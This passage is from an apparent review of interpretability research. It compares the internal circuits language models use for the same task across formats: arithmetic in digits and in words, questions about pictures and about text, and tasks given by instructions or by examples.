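Whether these heads changed mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. A head that fetches whichever fact the model needs is doing one job with different contents, like the heads that pass on a different position when the names in a sentence change order. But a list of shared heads would not show that the contents differ.

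The model may also use shared components for almost everything. Li and Subramani note that earlier researchers treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In one such case, 78 percent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's recipient circuit also served a task about colored objects. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

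Components found in one task's circuit but not in another's were rarely specific to that task. The exception was addition, where disabling these components removed 95 percent of accuracy on sums and 25 percent on the other tasks. Single neurons were much more specific. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's neurons did.

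## Case: arithmetic in digits, in words and in other languages

Nearly all of what researchers know about the individual neurons that language models use for arithmetic comes from problems written in digits. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared digits with number words. One found that the circuits for the two formats share only a small part, and the other found that the circuits are similar and largely interchangeable.

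### Adding in digits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to study arithmetic in four models, including Llama-3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5 percent) are enough to get the right answers.

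Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to the answer's remainder after division, or to only one of the two numbers in the problem. The model answers 158 because these small contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where that rule applied. Problems the model got wrong had no fewer matching neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer.

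*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. On the circle for 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one position, as on a clock face with ten hours. The other circles repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers. The models add by rotating the position on each circle by the right amount. This is compatible with many of the rules found in earlier work, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 4 could be detecting a position on the circle for 10. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for different digit positions, such as tens and ones.

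The account fits some models better than others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions that best match such circles carry 84 percent of the causal effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the mechanism also works on input without digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied part of the internal state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted total or, oddly, that total plus 100 in over 60 percent of cases. But the numbers in these questions are small, and the model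 doesn't have to write the total in words.

### Thirteen models and four formats

De Varda and colleagues gave 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half of the problems required carrying. One solved example in the same format preceded each problem.

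For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, and counted the top 1 percent as the circuit. The table compares each language's circuit with the digit circuit of the same model:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Share of circuit in common | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
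| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |

Chance overlap for circuits of this size is about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is about 14 times chance. But De Varda and colleagues report no unrelated task for comparison, so some of the shared neurons may not be specific to arithmetic. They also don't report the overlap between two digit circuits found from separate problems, which would indicate the highest overlap one could realistically expect. Rai and colleagues found an edge overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same prompts.

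The models whose English circuits overlapped most with their digit circuits tended to be the most accurate in English. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 13 models and several came from the same families. A more capable model might have both higher accuracy and higher overlap without one causing the other.

### Predicting success from circuit engagement

Comparing problems within one model avoids that difficulty. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each word problem engages the digit circuit by adding up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons on that problem:

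engagement = sum of score(u) over all neurons u in the digit circuit

Low engagement means that the digit circuit had little effect on the model's preference for its own answer, correct or not, over the answer it gives when the signs are flipped.

When engagement was low, the models' answers were almost always wrong. Accuracy rose with engagement, but the outcome also became harder to predict, since a model could engage the circuit and still make a mistake. The measure therefore predicts failure better than success. In English, engagement correlated with correctness in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. The median was 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. These correlations are moderate, and one of 0.38 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in correctness.

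Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers repeated the test with activation patching on the whole digit circuit. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, patching had a larger effect on problems the model solved. Random sets of neurons were much worse at predicting correctness.

Engagement could be useful for predicting errors because it requires no correct answers, only a format in which the model is known to do well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted correctness at least as well as two probes trained to do so on digit problems. But a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did about as well as engagement in English and better in the other two languages. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20.4 percent of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3 percent for engagement. The two measures together worked better than either alone.

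### Solving an expression or spelling it out

Kisako and colleagues compared arithmetic in digits with arithmetic in English words in five models. Their problems were easier. Each joined three numbers by addition, subtraction or multiplication, with the first number no higher than 20 and the others no higher than 50. The models also had to spell out expressions without solving them, so that "2 * 1 + 3" became "two times one plus three". This task uses the same input as the digit problems but requires no calculation.

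Each circuit contained the 2.5 percent of edges with the highest scores. The faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Circuit found on | Tested on sums in digits | Tested on sums in words | Tested on spelling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

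The digit circuit did 94 percent as well as the word circuit on words, and the word circuit did 90 percent as well as the digit circuit on digits. In the three Qwen3 models, each circuit did at least 87 percent as well on the other format as that format's own circuit. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, where the word circuit scored 0.26 on digits, compared with 0.41 for the digit circuit. Edge overlap between the two formats was also higher than for most other pairs of tasks.

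The arithmetic circuits did less than half as well as the spelling circuit at spelling out, even when the expression was the same. The separation is less clear in the other direction, because the spelling circuit scored 0.41 on digit sums. Kisako and colleagues think that 2.5 percent of edges is more than spelling requires, and that the circuit therefore includes some edges that happen to help with arithmetic. When they kept only enough edges for a faithfulness of 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuit did worse on other tasks.

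These results suggest that the circuit depends more on the task than on how the numbers are written. But the arithmetic circuits kept only 51 to 58 percent of Llama's performance on their own formats, well below the usual threshold of about 80 percent. The part of the calculation they leave out could still differ between digits and words. A circuit for choosing "is" or "are" also scored about 0.24 on arithmetic, so some of the apparent transfer comes from edges useful for many tasks.

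### Why the two studies give different impressions

Llama-3.1-8B took part in both studies and was about equally good at digits in each:

| | De Varda and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's accuracy in digits | About 97% | 96.0% |
| Llama's accuracy in English words | About 38% | 85.2% |
| Numbers in each problem | Two or three, with two or three digits each | Three, none above 50 |
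| Partner prompt | Same problem with the signs flipped | A different problem |
| Parts in the circuit | Top 1% of MLP neurons at the last token | Top 2.5% of edges |
| Main evidence | Overlap and engagement | Transfer and overlap |

The largest difference is in accuracy on words. Smaller numbers make the problems easier, and Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. A model could therefore be marked correct for starting "twenty-seven" with "twenty", even if it would get the last digit wrong. Scoring whole answers in Qwen3-8B hardly changed how well the circuits worked on word sums, so first-token scoring probably doesn't explain the transfer.

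In the study by de Varda and colleagues, Llama's digit circuit came almost entirely from problems the model solved, and its word circuits came mostly from problems it failed. The low overlap between the digit and word circuits may therefore reflect the difference between success and failure as much as that between digits and words. Further tests on Llama support this. In one, a circuit found from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict success in words, even though it came from the same format as the ordinary digit circuit. But that circuit was based on only 400 problems, so it may be less reliable.

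For the other test, the researchers chose problems so that Llama got 80 percent right in every format. Each format's circuit predicted success in all the others, with correlations of at least 0.26. De Varda and colleagues take this to suggest that all four formats use a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. They don't report the overlap between these balanced circuits. If it were much higher than 0.145, differences in accuracy between formats would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

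Low accuracy doesn't always prevent transfer. Qwen3-4B solved 92 percent of Kisako and colleagues' problems in digits but only 60 percent in words, yet its two circuits both scored 0.61 on digits and scored 0.58 and 0.60 on words. De Varda and colleagues did not test whether their digit and word circuits transfer, but these might also transfer well despite their low overlap, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits did.

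Whether a study compares neurons or edges could also matter. Kisako and colleagues treated each MLP block, with its thousands of neurons, as one component. If digits and words use different neurons in the same block, the edges could be identical while the neurons hardly overlap. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that BERT, an early language model, represents the digits 1 to 9 and the corresponding words in separate regions of its activation space, though it arranges them similarly in both.

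Yet a model that succeeds in several formats can use some of the same neurons for all of them. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, using only problems that the model solved. The neurons common to all three formats were enough to recover nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers disabled the other neurons in the later MLP blocks. However, the models always answered in digits, so these neurons might be shared because the output format is the same. In the other two studies, the answer format changed along with the question format.

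The thresholds probably matter less. Kisako and colleagues found the same broad pattern in Qwen3-8B with 5 percent of edges as with 2.5 percent. Naganna and colleagues found that overlap between formats was highest with 50 to 100 neurons per layer, less than 1 percent of the total, and fell as they added more. So raising de Varda and colleagues' threshold from 1 to 2.5 percent might not increase the overlap between formats.

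The two studies also used different partner prompts. Kisako and colleagues changed the numbers as well as the signs, so their circuits should include more of the components that read numbers than those of de Varda and colleagues. They nevertheless found digits and words to be more alike than de Varda and colleagues did, although one might expect this difference in prompts to make them look less alike.

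Based on the published data, accuracy is probably part of the explanation, but its effect can't be separated from whether a study compared neurons or edges, and whether it measured overlap or transfer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to find both neuron circuits and edge circuits using the same problems, solved in both formats, and test each kind of circuit for overlap and transfer.

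### A second mechanism or a missing ability

Suppose the digit circuit plays almost no part when a model reads "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". If the model still answers "sixty-six", something else has done the addition, so the model has two mechanisms for adding, which would be multiple realization. If the model answers "fifty-one", it may well have used a different process, but one that can't add these numbers. The model then has one mechanism for adding and can't add in words, at least for this problem.

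Low overlap between the circuits for two formats can reflect either multiple realization or a missing ability, but results on individual problems help distinguish them. If the 13 models had a second working mechanism for number words, they should have solved many problems written in number words while using the digit circuit little. De Varda and colleagues found almost no such problems. Their results are therefore better evidence of a missing ability than of multiple realization, even though the digit and word circuits share at most a quarter of their neurons.

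The researchers looked only at MLP neurons at the last token, so a model could still use different mechanisms to read digits and words before it adds them. The digit circuit can also be engaged to different degrees, and models may have relied on it only partly for some of the problems they solved.

A model may give a wrong answer because it fails to use a mechanism it has. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote arithmetic problems in 20 numeral systems, such as Devanagari and Thai. Four large models from 2024 and 2025 could convert most of these numerals into ordinary digits and could do arithmetic with ordinary digits, but they often failed to combine the two abilities. Their average accuracy fell by 66 to 87 percent when the problems used the other numerals. Listing the equivalent digits in the prompt helped more than any other change the researchers tried.

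A model can also add correctly and then go wrong at a later step. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the wrong month for questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state from these failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. The models that de Varda and colleagues studied may sometimes fail similarly, computing the right total but producing the wrong number word, which would help explain why engaging the digit circuit doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

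Naganna and colleagues took plain arithmetic problems that a model got wrong but solved when they were written as code or as word problems. They then gave the shared neurons the activations they had in the solved version. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication, while changing random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the failures came from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a different circuit.

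The repair is limited evidence of what went wrong in the original attempt. In Llama-3-8B, it replaced activations from layer 16 onward, and a probe could already read the answer from layer 19, so the new activations may have carried over the finished answer. If so, the experiment shows only that the formats represent answers in a compatible way.

An explanation of how a model adds digits is therefore more likely to hold for the word problems the model solves than for those it gets wrong. In Italian, the median model got more than nine out of ten word problems wrong.

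## Case: the same question about a picture and about a text

Switching from text to a picture is a bigger change of format than switching from digits to number words, because digits and number words both reach a model as text. A model can count the cups in a photograph or in a list of words, and most models are better with the list. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits for the two formats and found that the circuits share few parts. They then swapped parts between the circuits one stage at a time and found that most of the difference is in the stage where the model processes the picture.

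### How a picture becomes tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe a common design:

1. A vision encoder, which is a separate network trained on images, turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A connector, often just a small MLP, converts each list into the form that the language model uses for a token.
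3. The language model puts these image tokens in a row with the text tokens and runs them all through the same layers.

The language model therefore receives

[p₁, p₂, …, e₁, e₂, …]

where each p comes from a patch and each e from a piece of text. There can be many patches. One model, PaliGemma-3B, turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 image tokens, according to Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*.

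Krojer and colleagues built nine such models by training only the connector, and most described pictures reasonably well. The language model's weights never changed, so it processed the image tokens with components learned from text.

Models still do worse with pictures. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in questions from a standard knowledge test with pictures of the same things. All 42 models they tested became less accurate, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognizing things in natural images.

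### Five tasks in two formats

Nikankin and colleagues wrote five tasks in both formats and gave them to three models. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, first with text and then with pictures:

| Task | Content of the text or picture | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Several objects, such as cups and trees | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
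| Arithmetic | A calculation such as 56 + 14 | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
| Ordering | Four colored objects in a row | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
| Recalling a fact | A famous person or landmark | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
| Judging sentiment | A happy, sad or neutral scene | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

Each prompt contains the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), then the question, and ends at the token where the model produces its answer. The researchers used attribution patching to score every attention head and MLP neuron at each position, then took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average, text circuits contained 7 percent of these components and picture circuits contained 15 percent.

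To compare circuits of different sizes, they adjusted the overlap for chance:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

An overlap of 0 percent means that two circuits share no more than random ones would, and 100 percent means that they are identical. The overlap averaged 18 percent. It was almost zero where the model reads the data, 12 percent where it reads the question, and 38 percent where it produces the answer.

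The adjustment doesn't remove every effect of size. If one circuit is twice as large as another, their overlap can't exceed 50 percent even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The search also adds noise, as it did in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. Even so, 12 percent is surprisingly low for the question stage, where the model reads nearly the same words in both formats.

### Swapping one stage at a time

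Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether one format's parts could do the other's work. For the question stage, the test goes as follows:

1. Take the text circuit and remove the heads and neurons it uses at the question's tokens.
2. Insert the ones that the picture circuit uses there.
3. Disable everything outside this hybrid circuit and measure its faithfulness on text prompts.
4. Build the opposite hybrid, test it on picture prompts and average the two scores.

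If D, Q and A stand for the data, question and answer stages, and F for faithfulness, the result is

½ × [F(D_text + Q_picture + A_text, on text) + F(D_picture + Q_text + A_picture, on pictures)]

The researchers rescaled this score so that 1 matches the original circuits and 0 matches hybrids with the same number of random parts. Like other transfer tests, this one transfers only the list of parts.

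Swapping the question stage or the answer stage made little difference. In all five tasks, swapping the data stage worked no better than inserting random parts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work at the question and answer stages.

Another possible explanation for the successful swaps is that the two circuits share parts, which stay in place during the exchange. If the shared 12 percent accounts for most of the effect at the question stage, the hybrid will succeed whatever the other parts do. Random replacements would usually lack those shared parts, so beating them doesn't rule out this explanation. A stricter test would disable the shared parts and exchange only the rest.

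### Which stage could be a case of multiple realization

Polger and Shapiro's four conditions require two mechanisms to perform the same function in different ways. The difference between the mechanisms must also be distinct from the variation among things of the same functional kind.

The data stage clearly uses different parts for the two formats. Its function is the same only if described broadly, as "supply the facts that the question is about". In more detail, recognizing a cup in an image patch is a different job from reading the word "cup". Models are also usually less accurate with pictures, and the swap test points to this stage as the main functional difference. The data stage is therefore probably a "differently different" case, in which both the mechanism and the performance change.

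The question stage is the best candidate. Its function is the same in both formats, and either circuit's parts perform it about equally well. It is unclear whether the parts differ in kind. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), Polger and Shapiro count a digital watch and an analog watch as two realizations of a watch, but not two analog watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length. Two attention heads that fetch the same information in the same way would be like the two analog watches. The swap test shows that the parts are interchangeable but not how they work, so it can't distinguish two different mechanisms from two versions of the same one.

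The same uncertainty applies to the answer stage. It is a weaker candidate because more of its parts are simply the same.

### Feeding later representations back in

The swap test shows that the data stages differ, but it doesn't show that this difference makes models less accurate with pictures. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the problem was timing. They compared image tokens with the tokens of the matching text, layer by layer, and found that the two became more alike in later layers. By then, the model has already moved much of the picture information it needs to the question's tokens.

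To test this, they ran a model on a picture prompt and saved the image tokens' activations at a late layer. They then reran the prompt, replacing the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the saved ones. This technique, called back-patching, gives the question's tokens access to a representation of the picture that would normally be available too late.

Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32 percent of the gap between the formats. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging sentiment, but Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 points on recalling facts. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, so luck probably accounts for some of the improvement.

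The extra processing could also have helped by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, which cannot benefit from becoming more like text. The improvement was smaller for text than for pictures in about 79 percent of cases.

Back-patching is therefore evidence that the later stages can do more with a picture when they get a better version of it early enough. This fits the swap test and suggests that some errors with pictures come from a weakness in the data stage rather than from a separate, worse way of answering questions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) supports this for pictures of written text. Training a model on its own reasoning from the text version, paired with the image, raised its accuracy on images to at least the level for text.

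It is less clear that the later activations help because they resemble text. Nikankin and colleagues compared pictures and text at the same layer, whereas Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with text from many layers. Even at the input, the image tokens were most like text from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. Qwen2-VL-7B, which is in both studies, also showed this pattern. Image tokens may differ from text in the first layers because the vision encoder has already processed them, which would put them ahead of the text instead of behind it. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether this resemblance affects the model's answers.

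### Recalling facts from a name or a picture

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of timing in factual recall. To say which country a glacier is in, a model must first recognize the glacier and then recall where it is. Language models do much of this recall in early layers, at the tokens of the glacier's name. In three LLaVA models, which had relatively little training on images, a probe could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers onward.

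The researchers chose questions that the LLaVA models got wrong but the original language models got right. Copying early MLP outputs from the language model into a well-chosen position corrected 35 percent of the answers on average, compared with 16 percent for random positions. Back-patching corrected only 13 percent, perhaps because it improves the representation of the glacier without supplying the fact needed to answer.

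Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recalled facts about as well from pictures as from names. In both models, the same two groups of layers mattered for both formats, one at the name or picture and one at the last token. But Nikankin and colleagues, who also tested Gemma-3-12B as one of their three models, found almost no overlap between the two formats at the data stage.

These results are compatible because the two studies describe the model at different levels of detail. Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP blocks, while Nikankin and colleagues scored single heads and neurons. A name and a picture can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it. So Gemma-3-12B has one mechanism for recalling facts if we describe it by blocks, but possibly two if we describe it by neurons.

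### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translating a text changes the input less than replacing it with a picture, and researchers have found internal parts that are the same across languages, not just interchangeable. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's activations down into learned features and traced which ones led to the answer.

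The three prompts share the middle part of the process. There, features for smallness and for opposites, which respond in many languages, lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt and select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the shared part, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three traced circuits. Circuits for single prompts can therefore look rather different even when they have a shared part.

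Interventions gave stronger evidence of shared features. The researchers suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, without disturbing the rest. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal, so the experiment is clearer evidence of what the shared features can do than of how much they ordinarily do.

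Shared features are more common in the middle layers than at either end. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the experiment with single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern. Neurons for the concept were in the early and middle layers, while neurons for the language were most common in the final ones. This may partly explain why de Varda and colleagues, who looked only at the last token, found so little overlap between digits and Spanish or Italian number words.

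The picture tasks have no such split at the end, because the model answers in English whether the input is a picture or a text.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences shared more active features than the first sentences did. Tests on short prompts may therefore underestimate how many features two languages share.

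How much circuits overlap across languages also depends on what the languages' grammars require. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) covered subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and found partly shared circuits. The circuits for languages whose verbs change form to match the subject were more like each other than like the circuits for languages whose verbs don't. If one language doesn't need an operation, a difference between circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms for that operation.

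### When the question comes before the picture

Nikankin and colleagues always put the data before the question. A transformer processes each token using only earlier ones, so the question could not affect how their models processed the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first and found that it changes the image tokens.

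Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, received simple pictures of colored shapes. A probe on the image tokens could detect whether a shape was one the question asked about. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe performed at chance in early layers and best in middle to late layers. When the text before the picture contained no question, it stayed at chance in every layer.

The marker also affects the model's answers. Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between a shape's activations when the question was about that shape and when it was not, then added this difference to another shape's activations. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked how many green shapes there were, adding the marker to a blue cross could change its answer from "1" to "2". This worked about 60 percent of the time for counting and nearly always for two other tasks. A marker from one task usually worked in the others, and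 markers from the simple pictures also worked on photographs.

In later layers, asking the model to focus on shape or color strengthened its representation of that feature for each object. When the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer.

When the question comes first, the model does part of the search for the relevant object at the image tokens, which Nikankin and colleagues assign to the data stage. Their division into stages may hold only for prompts that put the picture first, and the order of picture and question is also part of the format. Song and colleagues did not test text versions of their tasks. Adding the marker from a picture to a word in a list would show whether the two formats share it.

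## Case: a task given by instructions or by examples

Prompts can differ in how they convey a task, as well as in whether they present its material as pictures or text. To get the opposite of "big", one can state the task, as in "Give the opposite of each word. big:", or give examples of it, as in "hot : cold, tall : short, big :". The right answer is "small" either way, although the prompts share only the word "big".

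Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that Llama-3.1-8B can be four times as accurate at giving opposites with one prompt as with another, even when the words tested are the same.

To answer either prompt, the model needs an internal state, called a task representation, that makes it give an opposite rather than, say, a translation. An instruction states the task, while examples leave the model to infer it, so the model could form the same representation in different ways. Evidence that both prompts produce the same representation is therefore not evidence that the model forms it the same way.

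### Function vectors

The best-known task representation comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged GPT-J's activations at the last token of many prompts that contained examples of words paired with their opposites. They then gave the model a single new word, with no instruction or examples, and added the average to its activations in layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3 percent of the time.

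They got a stronger effect by looking for the attention heads that carry the task:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers ("hot : short, tall : cold, big :") so that the examples no longer define a task.
3. Patch one head's average from step 1 into a run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer:

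   effect(head) = P("small" after the replacement) − P("small" without it)

4. Average the effects over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest ones, which in GPT-J means 10 of 448.
5. Add up these heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the network. On single words without examples, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a sentence beginning "When I think of the word", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent without the vector.

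The vector had little effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers the task and later layers carry it out. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found in 12 models that performance with examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, more than on the induction heads that copy repeated sequences. But function-vector heads are selected by averaging over tasks, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same heads can support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another.

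### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task but was about as long and as probable to the model. They used random-looking tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. A larger model wrote the real instructions for 50 tasks, and the researchers used the five that worked best for each task.

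The resulting vectors raised accuracy on single words from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. But most of the top 20 heads for instructions were not among the top 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models (a Jaccard overlap of 0.21) and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models (0.11). Chance would give less than one in either case.

A cut-off at 20 is somewhat arbitrary, especially for instructions, whose effects are spread over more heads. It is therefore useful to know how much the heads from one list do when the model receives the other kind of prompt. Davidson and colleagues' scores allow this comparison:

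| Model | Heads in both lists | Effect of instruction heads on example prompts, relative to example heads | Effect of example heads on instruction prompts, relative to instruction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 20 | 21% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7 of 20 | 16% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 20 | 23% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 of 20 | 25% | 28% |

The heads on each list have a much smaller effect on the other kind of prompt, and some of that effect probably comes from heads on both lists.

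Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads are more useful for examples than example heads are for instructions. This is true of the raw effects (0.0037 versus 0.0019 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), but the order is reversed when each effect is measured relative to the best heads for that kind of prompt, as in the table. The researchers also built mixed vectors and found that instruction heads with activations from example prompts usually worked better than example heads with activations from instruction prompts. This may be because activations from example prompts are more effective, whichever heads they come from.

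Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four models, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding one vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. Doubling worked less well when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

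### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues selected heads by which tokens their outputs favor, which can be calculated because the model picks each token from the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 22 of layer 13 favors "opposite" and "reverse" both after "The antonym of push is" and after a list of example pairs ending in "push". These words describe the task, not the answer, so Yang and colleagues call it a lexical task head. They call heads that favor the answer retrieval heads.

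Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 percent of the lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. A head qualified as a lexical task head if, in at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its ten most favored tokens was on a list of words describing the task. The overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because similar tasks also shared many of these heads. In addition, a head counts as shared only if it meets this criterion under both kinds of prompt, so the selection guarantees some similarity in what the shared heads output.

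Activation patching provides better evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is", and separately over examples such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They scaled up each average and inserted it into a prompt containing only "Japan:". The two averages raised accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from questions about currencies, which involve some of the same heads, did not have this effect. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the representation must be elsewhere.

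### Why some prompts fail

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. So did prompts with more examples. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. Similarly, de Varda and colleagues found that models usually failed at arithmetic problems that barely engaged the digit circuit.

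Yang and colleagues then replaced these heads' activations on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers, and more retrieval heads favored the right one. The amount of scaling matters: in a separate test with heads for programming languages, multiplying the activations by 6 made the model switch from JavaScript to Python, while multiplying them by 10 made it repeat the word "Python". As with the repaired arithmetic errors, a successful repair is therefore only limited evidence of what caused the original mistake.

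Yang and colleagues describe two ways a weak signal leads to a wrong answer. In one, the model gives a loosely associated answer. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, it may name the film *The Blues Brothers*, in which the car appears, instead of Dodge. In the other, the prompt suggests a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America", because North Korea could be the missile's maker or its country. Such prompts weakened the heads for companies and strengthened those for countries.

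Some of these answers may come from ambiguous examples rather than a failure of the model. In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. Accuracy was 94 percent with clear examples but 0 percent when the even number always came first in the examples. "Pick the first number" fits those examples equally well, so the model may have done that task correctly instead.

### Whether the two studies agree

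Both studies examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One found that instructions and examples share 4 of 20 function-vector heads, while Yang and colleagues found that they share 73 percent of lexical task heads. These results are compatible because they concern different heads. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads and found that the two sets were largely separate.

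The two papers' broader conclusions are also closer than their titles suggest. Davidson and colleagues found no common task representation in function vectors, but acknowledged that their method could have missed one elsewhere. The lexical task heads are a good candidate for such a representation, though Yang and colleagues say these heads are only part of how the model represents a task.

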